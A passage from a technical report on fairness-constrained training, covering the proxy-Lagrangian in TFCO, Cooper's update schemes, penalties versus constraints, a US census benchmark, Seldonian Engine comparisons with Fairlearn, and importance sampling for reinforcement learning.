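OxonFair searches through many thresholds on its validation data, so this data is not equivalent to safety data. In an experiment on detecting hate speech in tweets, Delaney and colleagues required a gap of at most 5 points between men and women on the validation data. They ran OxonFair with three different goals, and the gaps on the test data were 2.1, 7.3 and 8.5 points. All three were far below the unconstrained model's gap of 21.4, but two exceeded the limit. The researchers attribute this mainly to the small number of hateful tweets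 in the data. With so few examples, a Seldonian safety test would probably have returned NSF. OxonFair has no such outcome. If no combination of thresholds meets the limit even on the validation data, `fit` returns the one that comes closest.

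## How do libraries train neural networks under constraints?

Fairlearn's reductions method trains a new model in every round, which takes a lot of computation when the model is a large neural network. TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO) and Cooper instead adjust the Lagrange multipliers while a single network trains. The network learns by gradient descent on mini-batches, which are small random samples of the training data. As with the Engine's gradient method, gradient descent gets no useful slope from a limit on a rate, such as the share of applicants the bank refuses, because a tiny change in the weights rarely changes any decision.

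The average predicted probability is a smooth substitute for the rate, but a network can keep that average within a limit and still refuse too many applicants. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, warn that smooth substitutes can also restrict the model more than the user asked.

### The proxy-Lagrangian

Cotter and colleagues' solution, the proxy-Lagrangian, uses the smooth substitute only where training needs a slope. If f is the loss, g the true constraint and g̃ its smooth proxy, the basic idea is:

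θ ← θ − α_θ × (slope of f(θ) + λ g̃(θ))

λ ← max(0, λ + α_λ × g(θ))

The software uses the proxy to determine which direction to move the weights, and the true rate to determine how strongly to enforce the constraint. TFCO's default proxy is the hinge function. If the network refuses applicants who score below zero, the hinge for a limit on refusals is max(0, 1 − score). It is zero for scores of 1 or higher and grows linearly as the score falls below 1.

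Suppose the bank wants to refuse at most 25% of applicants, and four applicants have scores of 2, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.5. A few training steps later, their scores are 2, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1.

| | True refusal rate | Excess over 0.25 | Average hinge | Excess over 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| After | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With the proxy-Lagrangian, the multiplier stops rising at this point because the bank now refuses one applicant in four. If the hinge also controlled the multiplier, the multiplier would keep rising, and the network would approve more people than the limit requires.

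TFCO builds on Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan's (2018) *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, which treats training as a game in which one player chooses the weights and the other chooses the multipliers. With an ordinary Lagrangian, one player's gain is the other's loss, but a proxy gives the players different goals, and there is then no known efficient way to find a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. A weaker equilibrium is enough if the multiplier player has low swap regret, meaning that, in hindsight, it could have gained little by replacing every use of one multiplier setting with another. TFCO has a special optimiser for this, and its simpler Lagrangian optimiser uses additive updates like those above.

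The resulting guarantee assumes a routine that can find nearly optimal weights for any given multipliers. No such routine exists for neural networks in general, so the software uses gradient descent instead. The guarantee is also for a random mixture of models rather than a single network.

### Saving several versions of the network

The mixture is necessary because training may never settle on one good network. It can swing between networks that are accurate but violate the constraint and networks that satisfy it but are less accurate. Google Research's *TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO)* (2019) recommends saving a snapshot of the network at regular intervals and picking one at random for each new applicant. The snapshots can perform well on average even if no single one does.

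If a bank doesn't want to store hundreds of networks, TFCO can find a mixture of at most m + 1 snapshots, where m is the number of constraints, that is at least as good as choosing uniformly from all of them. Limiting the gap in approval rates in both directions takes two constraints, so three networks are enough. Applicants still face the same randomness as with Fairlearn's mixture. The bank can avoid it by having TFCO choose the best single snapshot, but this heuristic has no guarantee. Google Research notes that many problems need neither a mixture nor this selection step.

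### Writing constraints in TFCO

TFCO provides functions for common rates, which the developer combines using ordinary arithmetic. The bank's 15-point limit could look like this:

```python
everyone = tfco.rate_context(predictions, labels=lambda: repaid)
men = everyone.subset(is_man)
women = everyone.subset(is_woman)
gap = (tfco.positive_prediction_rate(men)
       - tfco.positive_prediction_rate(women))
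problem = tfco.RateMinimizationProblem(
    tfco.error_rate(everyone), [gap <= 0.15, gap >= -0.15])
```

The library creates the proxies automatically. Rates can express goals other than fairness. For example, the bank could limit churn, the share of applicants whose decision changes when a new model replaces the old one. The bank can measure churn even on applications whose repayment outcomes it doesn't know.

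Cotter and colleagues prefer constraints that compare each group with the overall rate, as Fairlearn does, to constraints that compare pairs of groups, because constraints on small datasets are more likely to lead to overfitting. They also prefer differences to ratios. Suppose the overall false positive rate is 8%, one group's rate is 12%, and no group's rate may exceed 125% of the overall rate. Training can satisfy this limit by raising the overall rate to 9.6%, which helps nobody. Google Research warns that small groups make the gradients noisy, and suggests supplying a separate dataset for each rare group so that every mini-batch contains enough of its members.

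A network that fits its training data perfectly can show no gap between groups on that data but still have one on new data, as the decision tree in the OxonFair experiments did. TFCO therefore has an option that uses one dataset to train the weights and another to update the multipliers. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method and studies how well constraints hold on new data. The second dataset resembles the Seldonian Engine's safety data, but training uses it repeatedly, so it can't also serve as a final test.

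In *Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library*, Zaldivar (2020) announced TFCO on behalf of its developers at Google. The last recorded change to the code was in July 2021.

### Cooper's parts

Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, describe TFCO as no longer actively maintained. They modelled their own library closely on it, but built it for PyTorch because machine learning researchers had largely moved there. A Cooper program has four main parts:

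- The `ConstrainedMinimizationProblem` holds the constraints. Its `compute_cmp_state` method, which the developer writes, returns the loss and the violations for a mini-batch.
- Each `Constraint` records whether it is an inequality or an equality and which form of the Lagrangian to use.
- Each constraint has a `Multiplier`, which stores its current λ.
- A Cooper optimiser wraps two ordinary PyTorch optimisers, one for the network's weights and one for the multipliers.

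In the simplest scheme, all updates happen simultaneously. For inequality constraints g(θ) ≤ 0 with multipliers λ, and equality constraints h(θ) = 0 with multipliers μ, the updates with plain gradient steps are:

θ ← θ − α_θ × (slope of f(θ) + λ g(θ) + μ h(θ))

λ ← max(0, λ + α_λ × g(θ))

μ ← μ + α_μ × h(θ)

Every right-hand side uses the old values. The multipliers for equality constraints can be negative because the network may miss its target in either direction. Cooper uses the measured violation and does not adjust for sampling error, whereas the Engine puts predicted confidence bounds into its Lagrangian.

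### One training step

Suppose the bank's network has a loss of 0.50 on a mini-batch, and its average approval probability is 0.62 for men and 0.42 for women. The gap is 0.20, so a limit of 0.15 gives a violation of 0.05. The current multiplier is 0.8, and its learning rate is 0.1. A single call to Cooper's `roll` function then does the following:

1. It clears the slopes left over from the previous step.
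2. It calls the developer's method and calculates the Lagrangian, 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.54.
3. It calculates the slope of the Lagrangian for each weight and multiplier. For the multiplier, the slope is just the violation, 0.05.
4. It moves the weights downhill and the multiplier uphill, to 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.805.

If the next mini-batch has a gap of only 0.05, the violation is −0.10 and the multiplier falls to 0.795. Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020) had used a slower schedule in *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning*, updating the multipliers only after each full pass through the data.

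Updating the multiplier after every mini-batch makes it respond to noise. With 50 men and 50 women in a batch, the gap in approval decisions has a standard error of about 0.10. Taking the absolute value of the gap also introduces a bias, because a network with no true gap will show an average absolute gap of about 0.08. Two one-sided constraints avoid this bias because they let positive and negative errors cancel out over many batches.

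Cooper supports the proxy-Lagrangian for constraints on a model's actual decisions. If a developer pauses training without saving the Lagrange multipliers along with the network, the multipliers will restart from their initial values when training resumes.

In April 2025, Gallego-Posada and colleagues described Cooper as actively maintained, and ten published papers had used it by then. Its automated tests compare its answers with verified solutions to convex problems. Unlike neural network training, these problems have no suboptimal local minima where the optimizer can get stuck.

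### Why training can oscillate or diverge

The updates to θ lower the Lagrangian while the updates to the multipliers raise it, which can keep both moving indefinitely. For example, if the loss is constant and the only constraint is θ = 0, the Lagrangian is μθ. The solution is θ = 0 and μ = 0, and training starts at θ = 1 and μ = 0 with both learning rates at 0.1.

| Scheme | Change to the updates | Distance from the solution after 100 steps |
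|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | None | 1.64 |
| Alternating | Updates μ first, then uses the new μ to update θ | About 1 |
| Extragradient | Takes a trial step, then steps from the original point using the slopes found there | 0.61 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Adds θ²/2 to the Lagrangian | 0.01 |

With simultaneous updates, θ reaches zero while μ is still large, so it overshoots. μ then reverses but overshoots too, and the pair spirals outward. Alternating updates keep the pair circling at roughly the same distance. The other two schemes bring it inward, and the augmented Lagrangian does so quickly because its extra term penalises any violation directly. In the one-parameter example at the start of the report, the loss itself curved upward, which was enough to make training settle.

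Cooper offers all four schemes, along with νPI, which changes how the multiplier responds. In its simplest form, with ν = 0, the update is:

λ ← max(0, λ + α_λ × [g_now + K × (g_now − g_previous)])

The first term is the usual constraint violation. The second makes the multiplier rise faster when the violation is growing and more slowly when it is shrinking, so the multiplier starts to ease off before the network reaches the limit. Engineers use the same principle, proportional-integral (PI) control, to stop a heating system from overshooting the target temperature. A larger K gives more damping, and a positive ν smooths the signal by averaging recent violations.

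No option guarantees convergence for a neural network. Gallego-Posada and colleagues say that simultaneous updates have worked in practice on constrained problems but can diverge on min-max problems in general.

### The case for constraints

A fixed penalty avoids these difficulties because its weight never changes. But Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), who also developed Cooper, argue in *Position* that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable.

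Sometimes no penalty weight gives the right answer. Suppose the task is to minimise cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below 0.5. The loss falls as x rises, so the answer is the largest permitted x, about 0.52. A penalised version minimises cos(x) + c × sin(x) for a fixed weight c. This curve is shaped like an upside-down bowl, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range, and no value of c gives 0.52. If c is below 1, the answer is π/2, where sin(x) is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the answer is 0, which satisfies the limit but has the highest possible loss.

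Plain multiplier updates fail here too. Even with the correct multiplier of 0.58, the solution is at the top of the upside-down bowl, so gradient descent moves away from it. Ramirez and colleagues found that x either oscillated around the solution or got stuck at one end. With PI control and strong damping, Cooper reached the correct solution for all eight limits tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. The advantage over penalties therefore depended on choosing a suitable update scheme.

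Their second argument is that penalty weights are hard to tune. They trained a linear classifier on 400 artificial points and required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100, and the same 20 values as learning rates for the multiplier. The penalty weight that came closest to the target gave 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. Fifteen of the learning rates reached 70%, with an accuracy of 84%. The other five, including a rate of zero, were too small to reach the target in time.

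Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty weight. The multiplier ended at 1.83, in the gap between two weights they tried, 1 and 2.15. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that penalties can't work than that multipliers are easier to tune.

The goal of another test was to remove half the connections in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven complete training runs, while earlier work had solved the same problem with a constraint in one. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% at every penalty weight, so a poor choice wasted training time but barely affected accuracy. Constrained runs took only 2% to 5% longer than penalised ones.

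Their third argument is that limits make accountability easier than penalty weights do. If a bank raises its limit from 15 to 20 points, anyone who reads the specification can see the change. Lowering a penalty weight from 3 to 2 may widen the gap just as much, but it looks like routine tuning. Cotter and colleagues make the related point that a limit means the same thing however many other constraints the model has, while penalty weights can interact in unexpected ways.

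### The case for penalties

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is better than a constraint for expressing a preference. A bank might want smaller gaps between groups if closing them reduces accuracy only slightly, without considering any particular gap unacceptable. The bank would have to invent a threshold to write this as a constraint.

Penalties are also simpler to use. The developer only adds one term to the loss, and doesn't need to choose an update scheme or check whether a multiplier has converged. Fairret, a PyTorch library that Buyl, Defrance and De Bie presented in 2024, provides penalty terms for fairness. Each term is smooth enough for gradient descent, and the developer sets its weight.

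In many projects, moderate tuning gives an acceptable result, and the bank can still check the finished model against its 15-point limit. Neither approach ensures that a gap will stay small on new applicants. The argument also applies only to penalties that put a fixed weight on the constraint function. Ramirez and colleagues exclude classical methods that penalise only the violation. The augmented Lagrangian combines such a penalty with a multiplier.

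### A benchmark on US Census data

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague tested constrained training on a more realistic task in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). They used census records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma to predict who earned more than $50,000. They divided people into white and non-white groups and removed race from the network's inputs. The network had two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units. The paper reports 194 parameters, but the connections between those two layers alone require 2,048.

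The constraint required the average losses for the two groups to differ by no more than 0.005. Because the loss changes smoothly, the researchers didn't need a proxy. The constraint doesn't directly control the share of each group that the network predicts will have a high income.

They compared four constrained algorithms:

- The augmented Lagrangian method (ALM) uses a multiplier and an additional penalty on violations.
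- SSL-ALM adds a smoothing term that keeps the weights close to a slowly moving average of their earlier values.
- Stochastic Ghost approximates the loss and constraints with straight lines at each step, then solves a small optimisation problem to choose a direction.
- Stochastic Switching Subgradient has no multiplier. It reduces the loss when the constraint holds on a mini-batch, within a tolerance, and reduces the violation when it doesn't.

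None of these algorithms has a convergence guarantee for this task. The network's loss and constraints are non-convex, they have kinks where units switch on or off, and the software can only estimate them from samples. Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed the published algorithms and found no proof that covers all these conditions together with inequality constraints. The proof for SSL-ALM, for example, assumes linear constraints.

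The baselines were ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and the same training with a fairret penalty. In the table, the loss and violation come from five 30-second tuning runs on validation data, and the other figures are averages of ten runs on test data. With two groups, the paper's independence score is half the gap in positive predictions, so the table shows twice that score.

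| Method | Validation loss | Validation violation | Gap in positive predictions, points | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.406 | 0.020 | 19.6 | 20.9% |
| SGD with fairret | 0.539 | 0.004 | 18.2 | 21.1% |
| ALM | 0.445 | 0.007 | 11.6 | 24.4% |
| SSL-ALM | 0.447 | 0.007 | 16.6 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.475 | 0.015 | 17.2 | 23.9% |
| Switching Subgradient | 0.567 | 0.003 | 20.6 | 21.2% |

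The validation figures for Stochastic Ghost use the settings that the paper's appendix selects, which differ slightly from those in its main text.

Switching Subgradient had the smallest constraint violation but a slightly larger gap in positive predictions than ordinary training. Groups can have equal average losses but different rates of positive predictions, so a bank that cares about approval rates should constrain them directly. SSL-ALM reduced the gap by three points and raised the error by 1.4 points.

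Kliachkin and colleagues judged ALM and SSL-ALM the best compromises and reported similar results on the test data. ALM's test figures don't fully support this. Sufficiency measures whether a prediction is equally reliable for both groups, and lower scores are better. ALM scored 0.221, compared with 0.061 for ordinary training, so either ALM made this form of unfairness much worse or the figure is a mistake.

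A second experiment used records from Virginia and compared five groups by marital status, requiring each group's average loss to stay within 0.05 of the average across groups. On the validation data, a simple penalty with a weight of 0.3 left a violation of 0.030. Raising the weight to 0.4 reduced the violation to 0.001, with a loss of 0.512. SSL-ALM needed less tuning, with violations of 0.001 or less at all four settings the researchers tried, but its loss was higher, between 0.530 and 0.542. On the test data, the penalised network eventually broke the limit for divorced people.

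Kliachkin and colleagues released a Python package containing the four algorithms and the benchmark. It can build constrained training problems from networks written in PyTorch or TensorFlow. It uses census data through the Folktables package, with definitions for up to 5.7 billion protected subgroups.

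## What do the comparisons show about accuracy, data and violations?

One run of the Seldonian Engine gives the bank a model or NSF. From that run alone, the bank can't know how often the Engine would return a model from other samples of the same size, or how often those models would break the limit. The toolkit's second Python library, Experiments, estimates both rates by running the algorithm many times.

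### Three plots from repeated training

The developer chooses a list of sample sizes and a number of trials for each. By default, the Seldonian Toolkit uses ten sizes, from 0.1% of the dataset to all of it. The library then plots three results against sample size:

- Performance is the accuracy, log loss or other score of the returned models.
- The solution rate is the share of trials that return a model.
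- The failure rate is the share of trials in which a returned model violates the constraint.

According to Seldonian Toolkit's *experiments.generate plots.PlotGenerator* page, the sample size includes both candidate and safety data. With 1,000 records and a 60% safety share, the Engine trains on 400 records, while an ordinary method trains on all 1,000. This count is reasonable because the bank has to collect 1,000 records for either method.

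The failure rate means little without the other two plots, because NSF counts as safe and an algorithm that never returned a model would have a failure rate of zero.

### Resampled data in place of the population

Whether a model violates the limit depends on how it behaves across the whole population. The bank has only its own records, so the library treats those as the population. For each trial, it draws a new dataset of the same size from the records at random, with replacement (bootstrap resampling), so some people appear several times and others not at all. The smaller samples are the first part of each new dataset, and the library checks every returned model on the original records.

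The method tests the algorithm properly, but on an artificial population. According to Seldonian ML, the result is a reasonable estimate of the failure rate for the user's actual problem, not the rate itself. A resampled dataset can't show whether future applicants will differ from past ones. It also can't reveal dependence between records, such as several loans from one borrower, because random draws make the records independent even if the originals weren't.

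Overlap between training and test data is another difficulty with small datasets. If the library draws 1,000 records with replacement from 1,000 people, it will pick about 632 different people. An ordinary method therefore trains on most of the people it is later tested on, which hides some of its overfitting. The Engine's solution rate is probably also higher than it would be with new people, because with 400 candidate records, about a third of its safety records will belong to people who are also in the candidate data.

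### The German Credit study

Seldonian ML's main example uses the German loan data, with 1,000 people and 59 input columns. The model predicts who is a high credit risk. The constraint requires the smaller of the two ratios between men's and women's positive rates to be at least 0.9, with δ = 0.05. The Engine ran 50 trials at each of 15 sample sizes, from one person to 1,000, for a total of 750 runs.

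Seldonian ML compared the Engine with unconstrained logistic regression, a random classifier that gives everyone a 0.5 probability of being high risk, and Fairlearn. Fairlearn used its demographic parity constraint with four ratio bounds.

| Method | How often it returned a model | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Seldonian Engine | Not in every trial, even with 1,000 records | None |
| Logistic regression | Always, except in some very small samples | Often |
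| Random classifier | Always | None |
| Fairlearn, all four bounds | Always, except in some very small samples | Often |

Logistic regression and Fairlearn sometimes failed on samples of about ten records or fewer because everyone in the sample had the same outcome. The Engine's log loss approached that of logistic regression as the sample size neared 1,000.

Fifty trials without a violation at any one sample size are limited evidence, because they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, slightly more than δ. The 750 runs together provide less evidence than 750 separate tests would, because the smaller samples are parts of the larger ones and many small samples return NSF.

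More data wouldn't have helped logistic regression much, because the 0.9 limit conflicts with the recorded outcomes. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2021) reports that 65% of women and 71% of men in this dataset are low credit risks. That makes 35% of women and 29% of men high risks, a ratio of 0.83, so a model that predicted every outcome correctly would violate the limit. If the constraint had counted low-risk predictions as positive, the same model would have passed, with a ratio of 0.92.

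Seldonian ML explains that the random classifier passes because its positive rate is 0.5 for everyone, so the library evidently averages predicted probabilities rather than counting yes-or-no lending decisions. The difference matters with only 600 safety records. Suppose they included 300 men and 300 women, and both groups had an average probability of 0.30. Under the Engine's bounds, the model could pass only if the standard deviation of the probabilities within each group was about 0.12 or less. Yes-or-no predictions would have a standard deviation of 0.46, and the test would need about 4,200 people per group.

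A model that passes with an average near 0.30 must therefore give most people a probability close to that average, and would put few of them above 0.5. Log loss is a poor guide to whether such a model is useful. Giving everyone a probability of 0.30 results in a log loss of 0.61, which is better than the random classifier's 0.69, but the bank can't use identical predictions to distinguish between applicants.

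### The rerun with Fairlearn's definition

Fairlearn compares each group's rate with the overall rate, so its constraint didn't match the Engine's. Seldonian ML repeated the experiment with an Engine constraint that compares men's positive rate with the overall rate, and set Fairlearn's ratio bound to 0.9. The results were very similar to those of the first experiment. The Engine needed more data than Fairlearn, but its models were safe, while Fairlearn's were frequently unsafe.

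The new constraint still differs from Fairlearn's because it doesn't compare women's positive rate with the overall rate. Suppose 700 men and 300 women have positive rates of 27% and 36%, which makes the overall rate 29.7%. The model passes because the men's rate is 91% of the overall rate, even though it is only 75% of the women's. This test is looser than comparing the two groups directly, which makes Fairlearn's violations more striking.

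Seldonian ML also ran a version with equalized odds, which limited the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates to 0.2. It concludes that logistic regression and Fairlearn frequently violate the constraints "for some definitions of fairness", a more qualified claim than it makes about the first two runs.

### Predicting student grades

The student-grades data allow a better test because they include many more records. Thomas and colleagues had data on 43,303 students in Brazil, including their scores on nine entrance exams. The task was to predict whether each student's average grade over three semesters would be at least 3.0. They ran 250 trials at each sample size for five definitions of fairness, each with δ = 0.05. In each trial, they tested the models on a larger set of students who weren't in the training sample.

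The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept the failure rate below 5% for every fairness definition and sample size. Fairlearn and another fairness method, Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one definition. With small samples, both often violated even the definitions they were built to enforce. In some cases, the Seldonian algorithms' reliability came with lower accuracy and fewer solutions, but with enough data they were about as accurate as the best alternatives.

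In a second experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the actual grades and limited the difference between men's and women's average prediction errors to 0.05 grade points. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all had differences of 0.27 or 0.28, which disadvantaged women. The three quasi-Seldonian versions had differences of 0.01 to 0.03, with slightly larger squared errors. A fixed penalty with a weight of 1.0 also met the limit on average, with a difference of 0.04, but a weight of 0.1 left a difference of 0.26. The researchers trained on all but one student each time, so the 43,303 training sets were nearly identical, and the experiment is much closer to a single test than to 43,303 separate ones.

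The Seldonian Toolkit team later repeated the yes-or-no experiment with the Engine. Besides switching from black-box search to gradient descent, they changed several things:

- They ran only the quasi-Seldonian algorithm.
- They used Fairlearn 0.7.0, because version 0.2.0 doesn't work with the toolkit's version of Python.
- They ran 50 trials at each size instead of 250.
- They set the demographic parity limit at 0.2 instead of 0.15, a change missing from their own list of differences.

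The Engine again satisfied all five constraints at every sample size. It needed slightly less data than the original algorithm to reach its best accuracy and a 100% solution rate. The team attributes this to the different search method. For demographic parity, the looser limit would also have helped.

Fairlearn's results changed the most. Version 0.2.0 never reached the best accuracy, while version 0.7.0 came close to it with almost any amount of data. Version 0.7.0's models still violated the constraints, and at most sample sizes they violated the disparate impact constraint with high probability.

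### Tests on artificial data

Researchers who use artificial data can test a model on newly generated cases instead of reusing old ones. Hoag and colleagues created a dataset of house prices with house size as the only input, and required the model to be similarly accurate in two zip codes. Linear regression violated the constraint every time, while the Engine never did. However, the Engine returned no models until it had roughly 1,000 records, and its squared error was higher. Hoag and colleagues say they chose this example to show the possible drawbacks, and that accuracy often suffers less on real data.

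The amount of data the algorithm needs depends heavily on the confidence bound it uses. In the résumé simulation, Thomas and colleagues limited the discrimination gap to 0.1. Their quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed about 10,000 applicants to return a model in more than half of the trials, while the exact version needed about 300,000. The exact version returned no model that broke the limit in the 200 trials at each sample size.

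UMass' *Plotting* tutorial has the most thorough check of the failure rate. It uses a separate implementation on the earlier problem, in which a line's squared error must stay between 1.25 and 2.0. The tutorial ran 1,000 trials at each of 12 sample sizes, from 32 to 65,536, and evaluated the models on about 6.5 million new points. The failure rate never exceeded 0.5%, while the limit, δ, was 10% for each constraint.

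The solution rate in this test levelled off at about 80%, even though acceptable lines exist. The doubled interval in candidate selection probably explains this, because as the dataset grows, the margin it provides shrinks as fast as the random differences between candidate and safety data. For a 40/60 split and δ = 0.1, a candidate exactly at the predicted limit passes about 79% of the time, whatever the size of the dataset. A bank that keeps getting NSF may therefore need a wider margin rather than more records.

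### Was Fairlearn given a fair test?

Fairlearn's tolerance applies to the training data, so it doesn't guarantee that the true gap stays within the limit, which is what the failure rate measures. If a developer sets the tolerance equal to the limit and training ends right at that tolerance, sampling error alone will put the true gap over the limit about half the time.

Training with a tolerance stricter than the actual limit could make violations much less common. Suppose the bank's limit is a gap of 0.15 in approval rates, and it has data on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with approval rates near 40%. The observed gap has a standard error of about 0.022. If training reduced the observed gap to 0.11, the true gap would exceed the limit only about 3% of the time, as long as the model didn't overfit. The developer would have to choose this margin without a guarantee, but someone also chose the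 margin used in the Engine's candidate selection.

The published comparisons tried several tolerances, but not all were useful. The student-grades replication used 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. A limit of 1.0 on the difference between two rates allows any difference, so that setting was effectively no constraint. For disparate impact, the loan study passed its settings to Fairlearn as ratio bounds. If the student-grades study did the same, 0.01 and 0.1 would permit almost any disparity, which would help explain why Fairlearn violated the disparate-impact constraint so often. The loan study also needed a fairly strict bound, because a ratio of 0.9 between two groups of equal size requires a Fairlearn bound of about 0.95.

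In the 2019 study, Fairlearn's code supported only two of the five fairness definitions. For the other three, Thomas and colleagues had it enforce equalized odds instead. They say that Fairlearn wasn't designed to limit disparate impact and that they included the results to show when it happened to work. The results for those three definitions show the value of a flexible constraint language more than a weakness in how Fairlearn enforces the constraints it supports.

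The most informative comparison would give both libraries the same safety test. The bank could add the held-out test described earlier to Fairlearn and discard any model that failed it. Thomas and colleagues suggest using Fairlearn as a component of an algorithm that rejects unfair models. With a valid bound, this procedure would be Seldonian, and both libraries would have the same guarantee. The comparison would then show which one returned more models and more accurate ones. None of the studies above made this comparison, so they show the value of a safety test but not that the Engine finds better candidates than Fairlearn does.

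### Evidence from other researchers

All of the results so far come from people who developed Seldonian algorithms. The broadest outside comparison that includes such an algorithm, by Islam and colleagues, is only partly independent. Two of its four authors were at the University of Massachusetts, and one of them, Alexandra Meliou, has written papers with Yuriy Brun, who co-developed the toolkit.

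The comparison covered 18 versions of 13 fairness methods on three datasets: US census incomes, the German loan data, and COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. Two of the versions were Seldonian, one for demographic parity and one for equalized odds. Each version was trained on 70% of each dataset and tested on the rest.

No method was best overall. Each improved the fairness measure it targeted but had unpredictable effects on the others. On the German data, the Seldonian version for equalized odds came close to perfect fairness on all five measures. Islam and colleagues give it little credit for this, because ordinary logistic regression also did reasonably well there. They counted low-risk predictions as positive, which partly explains why they found less unfairness in this dataset than Seldonian ML did. The Seldonian version for demographic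 parity was one of the few methods to run faster than those that only adjust a finished model's predictions.

Islam and colleagues measured how fair the models were, not how often they broke a limit chosen in advance. A method can reduce a gap from 0.30 to 0.16 and still fail a limit of 0.15, so their finding that every method helps is compatible with the high failure rates in the Seldonian studies.

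*Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (Jones, 2020) compared 28 modelling pipelines at the credit-data company Experian. Pipelines without a fairness method usually failed to produce adequately fair models. Fairness methods could fix this without a material loss of predictive power, but how well they worked depended on the dataset. Neither this study nor the census benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues included a Seldonian algorithm.

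*FairlyUncertain* (2024) reports results for the three kinds of method that Fairlearn offers. The table shows its results on COMPAS, with each method set to enforce demographic parity.

| Method | Error | Gap in positive rates | Ratio of positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 31.6% | 0.194 ± 0.027 | 0.542 ± 0.055 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 32.9% | 0.041 ± 0.025 | 0.902 ± 0.069 |
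| Grid search | 32.7% | 0.047 ± 0.058 | 0.991 ± 0.182 |
| Threshold optimiser | 34.4% | 0.042 ± 0.025 | 0.963 ± 0.107 |

Exponentiated gradient removed most of the gap and added only 1.3 percentage points of error. How reliable it looks depends on the limit. If the ± figures are standard deviations across runs, the average gap is more than four standard deviations below a limit of 0.15, so violations would be very rare. But about half of the runs would violate the limit in the German Credit study, which requires a ratio of at least 0.9.

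The nearest independent equivalent of a failure rate comes from *FaiREE* (2022), which introduces a different method with its own guarantee for finite samples. *FaiREE* tested four older methods on census incomes, each set to minimize the gap in true positive rates. For the best of the four, the gap stayed below 0.078 in 95% of runs. For the other three, including adversarial debiasing, which AI Fairness 360 also offers, the gap exceeded 0.2 in more than 5% of runs, so they would have broken even a limit of 20 percentage points more often than a δ of 0.05 allows.

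## How are constraints enforced in reinforcement learning and language models?

Reinforcement learning deals with decisions that affect what happens next, such as how much insulin to give a patient. The bank can test a new loan model on old records because it can see which past borrowers the model would have approved, but a hospital can't test a new dosing rule this way. If a patient received 8 units and the new rule would have given 6, the records don't show what the patient's blood sugar would have been on 6 units.

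A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For example, when blood sugar is high before a meal, a policy might give 6 units with a probability of 0.3 and 8 units with a probability of 0.7. An episode is one complete sequence of decisions, such as a day of doses, and is statistically independent of other episodes. Each action earns a reward, which is a number that measures how good the result was. The return adds up the rewards in an episode:

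G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount γ is between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. J(π) is the expected return of policy π. A constraint can set a minimum for J(π) or for the expected total of a second reward that measures harm, such as the low-blood-sugar score in the insulin example.

### Judging a new policy from old episodes

The Seldonian Engine estimates a new policy's return by importance sampling. From m episodes recorded under the old policy, it calculates

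Ĵ(π_new) = (1/m) × (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₘGₘ).

Each episode's weight w is a product with one factor for every step t:

π_new(Aₜ given Oₜ) / π_old(Aₜ given Oₜ),

where Oₜ is the observation at that step and Aₜ is the recorded action. The probability of a whole episode also depends on how the patient's body responds to each dose. Those probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel out, and the hospital doesn't need a model of the body.

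Suppose each episode has only one dose, and the old policy chose a low or a high dose with equal probability. Over ten days, the five low doses had an average return of −2 and the five high doses an average of −8. A new policy would choose the low dose 80% of the time. Each low-dose day gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each high-dose day gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The new policy's estimated average return is −3.2, compared with −5 for the old policy.

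According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial H*, an introduction to reinforcement learning with the Engine, these estimates are unbiased. Candidate selection and the safety test therefore work much as they do for a loan model, but with one value per episode instead of one per person.

### Why long episodes need so much data

The weights can become very large because the ratios multiply. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to choose the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the episode's weight is 1.2²⁰, or about 38.

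Suppose there are two possible actions, and at every step the old policy chooses the first with probability 0.75 and the new policy chooses it with probability 0.9. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.2 for the first action and 0.4 for the second. Only about one recorded episode in 315 uses the first action in all 20 steps, but on average those episodes carry 12% of the total weight. As a rough guide, 1,000 old episodes are then worth about 100 episodes recorded under the new policy. If each episode had 100 steps instead of 20, it would take more than 80,000 old episodes to match one new episode.

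Hoeffding's inequality requires even more data because its margin grows with the largest possible weighted return. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a weighted return in the 20-step example can be as high as 38. With 1,000 safety episodes and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.5, which is wider than the range of returns. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 220,000 episodes, compared with 150 if they were recorded under the new policy.

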